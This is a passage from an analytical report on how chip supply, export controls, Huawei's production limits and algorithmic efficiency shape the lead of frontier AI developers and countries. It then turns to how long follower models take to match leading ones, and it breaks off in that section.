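Suppliers hesitate to build a plant for orders that may vanish. A buyer can take on part of that risk by paying in advance, or by signing a multi-year order that it has to pay for even if its plans change. In return, the supplier reserves future wafers, packaging slots or memory for it. A rival that has the same money a year later has to wait for the next expansion in capacity.

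Buyers now commit to chips well before delivery, as Anthropic's orders show. In April 2026 it agreed with Google and the chip company Broadcom on about 3.5 GW of Google's TPUs, starting in 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*, published after Broadcom's results for the quarter that ended in early August, described Anthropic's demand as 5 GW of chips in 2027 and another 10 GW in 2028. The combined 15 GW is more than ten times the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025. OpenAI expects more than 5 GW of its own Broadcom chips in the company's 2028 fiscal year.

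Neither developer can pay for this out of current profits. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has therefore brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 GW of computing for the two by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion in financing closed in June, for 1 GW that Anthropic was already installing. At that price, 20 GW would cost $700 billion. A developer's place in the queue for chips now depends partly on how confident lenders are in its future revenue.

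Buyers also go directly to the memory makers. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, with a target of 900,000 memory wafers a month. Epoch AI cites some estimates that China's total memory production will reach 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. A letter of intent does not commit the buyer to purchase anything, so it secures a weaker place in the queue than a prepaid order. OpenAI also agreed with SK Telecom and several Samsung companies to explore new data centers in Korea, according to IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society.

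The calendar-lag formula converts a place in the chip queue into a compute lead. If two developers both double their compute every six months and one receives each delivery six months before the other, it has twice as much compute until the rival's orders arrive on the same schedule.

### Custom chips as a second source

For years, good access to Nvidia's accelerators was an advantage, but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have weakened it. Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce the TPU, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. Because the newer chips are also faster, the combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

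Epoch's separate estimate for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips for 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or an average of 5.75 million H100-equivalents a quarter. Broadcom's TPU shipments were therefore about 35% of Nvidia's quarterly average. The actual share that quarter was probably a little lower, since Nvidia's output likely grew during the year.

Broadcom's revenue from AI chips reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, 221% more than a year earlier, and the company expected $21.7 billion in the fourth, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, calls the newest TPU at least comparable to Nvidia's Rubin, but he sells the chip, so the claim needs independent tests. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip.

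Amazon's chip shipments are harder to track from outside. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with support from the design companies Marvell and Alchip. The most visible sign of its scale is the New Carlisle site, which runs on Trainium2 chips.

Once a developer has adapted its programs to custom chips, it no longer depends on Nvidia's prices and allocation decisions. But these chips need the same TSMC wafers, packaging and memory as Nvidia's, so they mostly change who gets the supply. If Nvidia's share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) falls from 52% to 44%, the supply left for everyone else rises by a sixth even if production doesn't grow. A lead based on favorable treatment by Nvidia has become easier to overtake, but one based on reserved memory or packaging is still hard to overtake.

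### Export controls as a national lead

American companies compete for places in this queue, but US export controls shut Chinese companies out of much of it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory. The restrictions also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so TSMC has to follow them.

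Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best accelerators could often rent remote access to them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, closed most of that gap with its latest rule, which took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

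Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main terms:

- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the receiving data center will supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
- Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's peak operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each. Sites that work together as one count as a single data center.
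- Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.
- Advanced chips now need a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers that have American headquarters.
- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is harmless.

The threshold of 12 million units is low, equal to about 760 H100s. Each H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units. Four or five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks would exceed the threshold.

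Nvidia said on November 17 that it would end all sales to China, whose government has also been keeping Nvidia's chips out. Washington has applied the same legal power to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licenses to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?*, the paper that recounts this, puts the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90%. Most other countries therefore depend on decisions made in Washington or Beijing.

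### Routes around the controls

Chinese companies have kept close to the frontier partly by getting foreign hardware in other ways.

| Route | Estimated scale | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM bought before the December 2024 controls | About 13 million stacks, enough for 1–2 million Huawei chips | Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026 |
| TSMC wafers that Huawei bought through another company, Sophgo, in 2024 | About $500 million | Huawei now relies mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC |
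| Smuggled accelerators | 290,000–1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | US crackdown began about a year ago |
| Smuggled HBM | Enough for about 80,000 Huawei chips in 2026 | Probably continuing |
| Accelerators rented abroad | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Needs a license since November 19 |

The smuggled-memory figure is the weakest. Epoch derived it from unexplained revenue jumps at two memory distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result a scenario. The figure for rented chips comes from the South China Morning Post, as reported by the Russian site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The same report forecast 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but that forecast dates from October, before the new rule.

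Renting chips abroad was important despite its legal obscurity. A million H100-equivalents is more than Huawei will produce in 2026. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rented the vast majority of its Nvidia compute abroad and used it to train Kimi K3 in the summer, according to reporting by The Information summarized in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

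Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen that interval to 12 months or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If the interval grew to 12 months and each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance at half its old speed and fall another six months behind every year against a rival that kept to the old pace.

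That is probably near the worst case, because Moonshot could make each release a bigger improvement, move work to Chinese chips, or rent from a provider that has a license. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, though that estimate also reflects American developers' efforts to stop distillation.

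How much rented compute Chinese companies lose will depend on enforcement. They can still lease through intermediaries, so a data center has to know who is actually renting its chips before it can apply the rule. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like banks' "know your customer" checks because it cannot otherwise see how Chinese companies use rented chips.

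### How much Huawei can replace

If the foreign routes close, China's developers will depend mainly on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 of them in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, which is also the number Huawei expected, according to The Wall Street Journal. Those 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The highest share in Epoch's range is 6%.

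Memory explains most of the shortfall, and it also shapes which chips Huawei makes.

| Ascend chip | Where its memory comes from | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

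About a third of the 2026 chips rely on foreign HBM, and most of that HBM is stock that Huawei cannot legally replace. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The 950PR avoids the HBM bottleneck by specializing in prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory speed.

SMIC's factories are the other constraint. Without ASML's most advanced machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older ones, which raises costs and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch doubts that Chinese companies will produce the advanced machines themselves before 2030.

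Defects penalize large chips heavily. If they fall at random on a wafer, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimeters, of which 70% are assumed to work. At the same defect rate, only about 18% of the 665-square-millimeter dies in the Ascend 910C would work, compared with 35% of the 400-square-millimeter dies in the Ascend 950. The smaller die gives Huawei about twice as much working silicon per wafer. But the new chip does only about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, less than the 910C it follows.

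CXMT is expanding quickly. Figures from SemiAnalysis that Epoch uses have it starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A finished accelerator follows about five months after its memory wafer. Counting only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch calculates the gap as follows:

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, so its output is roughly 200 times as large.
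- In 2028, Nvidia has 11 times as much memory and pairs each gigabyte with 9 times as much computing power, so its output is roughly 100 times as large.

More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) halves the gap between Huawei and Nvidia but doesn't close it, because Nvidia's chips improve in the meantime. Smuggling would make little difference. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

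### Estimating Horinger from its cooling towers

Production estimates cover how many chips Huawei makes, and the Horinger study examines how one large Chinese site uses them. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They excluded the North zone because its roofs have too little cooling equipment for AI servers. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

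Cooling equipment shows how much power a building could support, which may be more than it uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* therefore applies the surrounding district's reported rack occupancy, about 76%, which lowers the estimate for the four buildings to about 216 MW. Three of them, totaling 170 MW, were running by August 2026, judging by water vapor above a cooling tower, color smears that moving fans leave in satellite images, and cars parked outside.

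Cottier and Bye then worked out which chips Huawei had sold about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 910Cs would be about 11% of all those sold by March 2026, a believable share for one of the country's biggest sites.

The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's summer capacity. The central figure, 7%, was out of date by late November, when Colossus 2 had grown and Horinger was at about 5.5% of its capacity. Colossus 2 also did about two and a half times as much computation per megawatt as Horinger.

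The study compares only two sites, so it is weaker evidence about the two countries' totals. Two other Chinese data centers probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and the search may have missed some. Counting in H100-equivalents also overstates the Ascend chips' useful performance, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's does. But no plausible error in the estimate would bring Horinger close to the American site's computing capacity.

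Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in February 2028. The world's largest site passed that level in about February 2025, so Horinger's lag would grow from 27 to 36 months. An unconfirmed second phase of up to 50 buildings could shorten the lag if Huawei had enough chips to fill them.

According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, DeepSeek plans to order Ascend chips on a large scale for a bigger site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. The site may partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. At Horinger's current compute per megawatt, a full gigawatt would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is a third of what Colossus 2 already had in November 2026, and it would use up more than half of Huawei's output for the year.

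### Whether controls widen the gap or speed up substitutes

The case for strict controls is that the gap compounds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated Huawei's computing output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also expected the best American chips to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by 2027, close to Epoch's figure of 17.5. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, should have about twice the transistor density of Huawei's chip and stack at least two layers of processor. Because these improvements multiply, the difference would be nearly fourfold before counting larger packages. Huawei plans to stack its Ascend processors too, but only from 2030.

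Opponents of the controls answer that they give Chinese companies a reason to build what they would otherwise have bought. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run inference for popular models and have begun to run training, while scarcity pushes developers toward methods that need less compute. Epoch itself describes a cycle that could speed this up, in which Chinese developers push Ascend chips to their limits and find the weak points, Huawei fixes its software and adjusts its next design, and the better hardware attracts more developers. Nvidia gained much of its software advantage this way.

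The shift from Nvidia to Chinese chips is at an early stage. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least several more years.

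The disagreement is largely about whether Huawei lacks customers or chips. In September 2026 it lacked chips, and it shelved overseas sales because Chinese demand exceeded what it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). When Huawei already sells everything it makes, keeping Nvidia out of China cannot raise its output much in the short run, whereas the controls on memory and lithography limit production directly.

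The evidence suggests that export controls will widen the gap in compute over the next few years. The argument that they encourage Chinese substitutes gets stronger from about 2028, when Chinese memory becomes less scarce and Huawei can make more chips to meet additional demand. That argument is already stronger for software and efficient methods, which developers can improve without waiting for a new plant. Controls on finished chips and on chipmaking equipment also have different effects. Selling China more Nvidia chips would slow the growth of Huawei's software ecosystem, but it would immediately give Chinese developers far more compute.

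### Quarters for a company, years for a country

A developer that falls behind in the chip queue has several ways to recover, and a country that cannot use the queue has few.

| Kind of lead | What the follower has to do | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| A developer has more chips today | Rent existing chips, if anyone will part with them | Weeks |
| A developer ordered earlier | Order the same chips | About half a year |
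| A developer reserved scarce memory or packaging | Wait for the supplier's next expansion, or find another chip with its own allocation | Several quarters, at most about two years |
| A country makes more chips | Build memory plants, advanced foundries and lithography machines | More than four years |

The times for developers assume that the rival can borrow money and has a site with power for the chips. Anthropic gained compute that quickly when it rented Colossus 1. A very large reservation could protect a lead for longer, since Anthropic and OpenAI have orders running through 2028. But memory makers will open new plants during the same years, and both companies are buying at once.

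The US lead over China is much harder to close. Huawei's 2026 output is smaller than the one to two million H100s that TSMC made in 2024, so Huawei is more than two years behind in production. Catching up to Nvidia's current output would take even longer. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than the 23 million Nvidia is making in 2026.

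Export rules can change within months. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it, and a November 2026 rule repealed most of it. If the US government licensed a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output for export to China, and the Chinese government let the chips in, Chinese companies would get about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei can make this year.

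## How better algorithms lower the compute that a capability needs

A developer that cannot get more chips can still build more capable models, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability every year. This reduction is usually called algorithmic efficiency. The methods include the model's design, the training procedure and, in practice, the choice of training data. They weaken a lead in compute because a rival can match the leader's old results with fewer chips, though the leader can also use the same methods on more chips.

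Researchers measure a method by its compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines this as the ratio of the compute the old method needs to the compute the new one needs for the same performance, so a method that needs a third of the compute has a gain of three. Running that comparison at frontier scale would be very expensive, so researchers mostly infer the gains from released models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* derives a gain of two to five times a year from this case.

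### Estimates from three to sixty times a year

Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 2012 to 2023. The paper uses more than 200 evaluations of language models on standard collections of text. It fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of its training data, and lets each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year.

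The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that gives reasoning models much of their ability. The fit also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, which is false and could make the result much too high or too low.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the measurement to recent models. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability, and then related capability to training compute:

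capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute when the methods stay the same, and b rises as the methods improve. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same training methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This estimate depends heavily on k, since using the value from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of four and using the value from Llama 3.1 gives twenty.

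*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest well-known estimate. It measures how quickly the training compute that later developers need to match an existing level of capability falls. For each score on a widely used index of benchmarks, the method picks out the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them and fits a line through them. A weighted average of the lines for 2023 to 2025 shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 60 a year, or halving about every two months. The median line gives a factor of 16 a year.

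There are good reasons to doubt the estimate that the compute needed falls 60-fold a year. Each trend line rests on a handful of models, and one of them gives a 30,000-fold fall a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that difference would imply a 244-million-fold fall, but the likelier explanation is that the two companies used their compute very differently. Developers also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which raises scores more than usefulness. Counting only training compute leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. Some models that need little training compute learn from the outputs of stronger models, whose training compute isn't counted either.

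That last objection matters more for judging how fast the frontier can move on a fixed budget than for a leader worried about imitators, who will use whatever help they can get. The best guess in MIRI's analysis is that the compute needed to catch up falls 20-fold a year, with a range of 2- to 200-fold.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of ten a year, counting all stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a more cautious range of two to six.

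| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 1.8–5.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1–50 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Compute for equal performance | – | 2–6 times |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2–50 times |
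| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | 2–200 times |

Trained models have also become cheaper to run, which helps a follower serve customers with fewer chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year. To isolate the part due to algorithms, it divided the price decline for open-weight models, where competition leaves little profit margin, by the decline in hardware prices. The result was an algorithmic improvement of about a factor of three a year.

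### How long a tenfold budget lasts

These rates can be turned into a catch-up time. Suppose the leader spends R times as much on training as the follower. Each year the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor a, compute per dollar rises by a factor h, and the follower's budget grows by a factor b. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

catch-up time = ln(R) / (ln a + ln h + ln b)

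Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and compute per dollar rises 1.4-fold each year. If the follower's budget stays the same, it would match the leader's current capability in ln(10) / ln(3 × 1.4), or about 1.6 years. If its budget triples every year, it would take ln(10) / ln(3 × 1.4 × 3) years, or about 11 months.

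By the time the follower matches today's frontier model, the leader will have advanced beyond it. Effective compute is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the gains from better methods. The table shows each developer's effective compute on the day the follower catches up to today's frontier model, whose effective compute is set at 1. It assumes that both developers have the same methods and pay the same for chips.

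| Budgets | Time until the follower reaches 1 | Leader's effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay the same | 1.6 years | 10 |
| Only the leader's triples yearly | 1.6 years | 58 |
| Both triple yearly | 11 months | 10 |
| Only the follower's triples yearly | 11 months | 3.7 |

Better methods multiply both sides equally, so the ratio between leader and follower changes only when one budget grows faster than the other. In the last row, the follower would catch up after 2.1 years.

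With k at 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability on the benchmark scale, and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. By this rough estimate, a tenfold lead in training compute equaled about eight months of progress at the 2025 pace, or six to ten months depending on the Llama generation. The 58-fold lead in the second row would equal about 15 months.

Current growth rates are a little higher than those in the example. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar is rising by a factor of 1.49 a year and the cost of frontier training runs by a factor of 3.5. At these rates, the time a follower with a tenth of the budget needs to reach today's frontier depends on the efficiency estimate as follows.

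| Yearly fall in compute needed | Follower's budget stays the same | Follower's budget grows 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 25 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 18 months | 10 months |
| 6 times | 13 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 6 months | 5 months |

Estimates of efficiency differ by a factor of thirty, but for a follower whose budget grows as fast as the frontier's, this changes the estimated lag only from twelve months to five. The uncertainty matters much more for followers with flat budgets, such as universities and small companies.

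### Wider access and a higher frontier

The two halves of the example illustrate two effects that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect raises the performance that any budget can achieve, including the largest.

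Their main example of the access effect is an image classifier that recognizes 93% of the pictures in a standard test. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. To show both effects together, they imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the other two are well past it, so capabilities spread without changing the order of the developers.

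Several things can break this pattern. If a task has a performance ceiling, the leader runs out of room to improve and the others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one is of little use. In direct competition, a small lead can matter a lot, since a trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit. Followers may also get efficiency gains late because they lack the leader's methods. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's design in 2023.

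### The argument that extra compute stops mattering

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that something like a ceiling applies to AI models in general. If so, it would matter a great deal for frontier competition. The "meek" models are those trained on small, fixed budgets.

They start from a scaling law for language models. A model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and with C operations of training compute it is

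loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. The loss above 1.7, called the reducible loss, falls slowly as compute grows. Doubling the compute cuts it by about 10%, and ten times the compute cuts it by 30%.

Two developers start with the same budget. The meek developer keeps its annual spending constant, but its effective compute still grows 3.9-fold a year because algorithms improve 2.8-fold and hardware 1.4-fold. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. Each developer's reducible loss, as a share of its starting value, then changes as follows.

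| Years | Leader's spending advantage | Meek model's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 80.9% | 66.4% | 14.5 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 49.3% | 25.5% | 23.8 |
| 5 | 580 times | 34.7% | 12.9% | 21.8 |
| 10 | 336,000 times | 12.0% | 1.7% | 10.4 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then closes, even though the leader's spending advantage keeps multiplying. Both models approach the same floor, and the leader is already so close to it that more compute hardly helps. Under an older scaling law with a smaller exponent, the gap still peaks, but after about ten years.

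The algebra is sound. Whether it describes competition between AI developers depends on its assumptions, of which three look doubtful:

- The model learns from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues themselves say that they are uncertain about models that learn by reinforcement or from synthetic data, which can acquire skills that no text contains.
- Both developers get the same algorithms at the same time. Secrecy would slow the meek model down, though it would still converge as long as some improvements reach everyone.
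- A small difference in loss is a small difference in use.

Small differences in a model's loss matter much more on long tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from an MIT group, uses a simple approximation in which every token of an answer has to be right, so the chance of success is e^(−reducible loss × number of tokens). Suppose one model has a reducible loss of 0.0005 per token and another 0.0001. On a 100-token answer they succeed 95% and 99% of the time, a difference few users would notice. On a 10,000-token task they succeed 0.7% and 37% of the time. The first model is useless for the longer task, but the second is worth having if someone can check its work.

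Fogelson and colleagues generalize this into a rule about performance measures. If a measure has an upper limit, the gap between a leader and a follower always closes eventually. If it has no limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Many abilities can be measured on either kind of scale.

| Ability | Measure with a limit (gap closes) | Measure without a limit (gap persists) |
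|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Share answered correctly | How many times rarer errors become |
| Chess | Win rate against people | Strength against other programs |
| Software work | Chance of finishing a one-hour task | Longest task finished half the time |

A chess program on a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer matters to anyone who only wants to beat people. It still matters to developers whose programs compete with one another.

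The same reasoning applies to two rivals whose budgets both grow but stay at ten to one. Under the scaling law, the follower's reducible loss is always 10^0.155, or 1.43, times the leader's. The difference between the two losses shrinks toward zero, but the leader can always handle tasks about 43% longer at the same success rate. The real advantage may be larger. Under the fitted conversion from Ho and colleagues' 2025 benchmark scale to task length, a tenfold difference in compute makes the leader's tasks about four times as long.

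Gundlach and colleagues also looked for convergence in the market. On a harder version of MMLU, models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens performed nearly as well as the best models available. But when they sorted open models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap stayed constant or widened. Cheap access to strong models has therefore spread faster than the ability to train them.

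The meek-models argument is better as an explanation of why older capabilities come to need little compute than as a prediction that smaller developers will catch up with the leaders, whose customers increasingly pay for long tasks. It implies that a country with less compute will probably reach any fixed capability eventually, so chip export controls can only delay this. The controls can maintain a gap for much longer where the two sides compete directly.

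### Methods that need scale to pay off

The calculations above assume that a better method helps everyone equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using small models to study a decade of improvements. They removed later improvements, such as newer activation functions and optimizers, from a modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Including improvements that they could only take from the literature still left the total under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

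The researchers then trained models of increasing size to see whether the gains changed with scale. Most did not. The large exception was the switch from the LSTM, the standard language model design until 2017, to the Transformer, which nearly all current models use. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage in these experiments was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, so it grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. An analysis of Chinchilla scaling, a change in how developers split compute between model size and training data, also found a gain that grows with scale.

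In an extrapolation to the compute of 2023 models, the two changes account for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of a reconstructed 3,360-fold gain. But at 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware.

If future improvements are like the Transformer, the budget example understates the leader's advantage. A new method whose gain grew 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute would turn a tenfold lead in compute into a 26-fold lead in effective compute. But such changes have been rare. A follower with a tenth of a frontier budget would still get most of the benefit, because it has far more compute than was used for the small models in which the gains nearly vanished.

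The evidence for these large figures is thin. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the result for frontier models is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. The researchers did not test better data, and they left out post-training and everything since 2023. Tuning the LSTMs more carefully at each size might also shrink the gap.

Better data may explain much of the rest. If compute efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The differences in their design cannot easily explain a gap that large. Epoch AI, drawing on arguments by the researcher Beren Millidge, thinks that better data played a large part. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend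 billions of dollars on data. A small developer with excellent data can gain a lot without many chips, although it still needs money.

Scale also affects who discovers improvements, because a developer has to run fairly large experiments to tell good methods from bad ones, and most of those experiments fail. A method that helps only large models looks unremarkable in a small test. Training models to reason step by step, for example, would probably have been a waste of effort on GPT-2. It is also common for a method to work at small scale and disappoint at large scale, a problem on which Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

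Suppose a convincing test takes 2% of the compute of a final training run. A leader that sets aside as much compute for tests as for the final run can try 50 ideas. A follower with a tenth of that compute can try five at the same scale, or 50 at a smaller scale where the results may mislead it. The scaling experiments had the same problem, since they used small models for lack of compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility, in an appendix, that researchers may have found so many methods that favor large scale because their employers were scaling up. If so, developers who expected to stay short of compute would look for different methods, and might find some that work well with little compute. Chinese developers under export controls have the strongest reason to look. If the technology itself favors scale, their best hope is to learn which of the leaders'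 expensive experiments succeeded.

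## How long followers take to match leading models

Followers learn which of the leaders' experiments worked, and several groups now measure how long that takes. Most compare open-weight models with the closed models that leading developers offer only through their own services. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, so the gap between open and closed models largely overlaps with the gap between China and the United States.

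### The measured lags

Epoch AI compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch uses a method from exam research to estimate a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that together best predict all the observed scores. This allows it to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. On average, the lag was four months and the gap in score was 8 points. Epoch AI had earlier done the same for January 2023 to October 2025 and found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

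The word "significantly" makes this test generous to followers, because the scores are uncertain and a closed model counts as ahead only if it is clearly better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag in 2026 rose to six months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which are also about 8 points apart.

Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index in that period was American.

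Epoch's scores from May 2026 also allow a rough estimate of each laboratory's lag. The table lists a leading model from each laboratory, the newest frontier model it outscored, and the next frontier model, which it did not outscore. The lag is measured from the release dates of those two frontier models to the release date of the laboratory's model.

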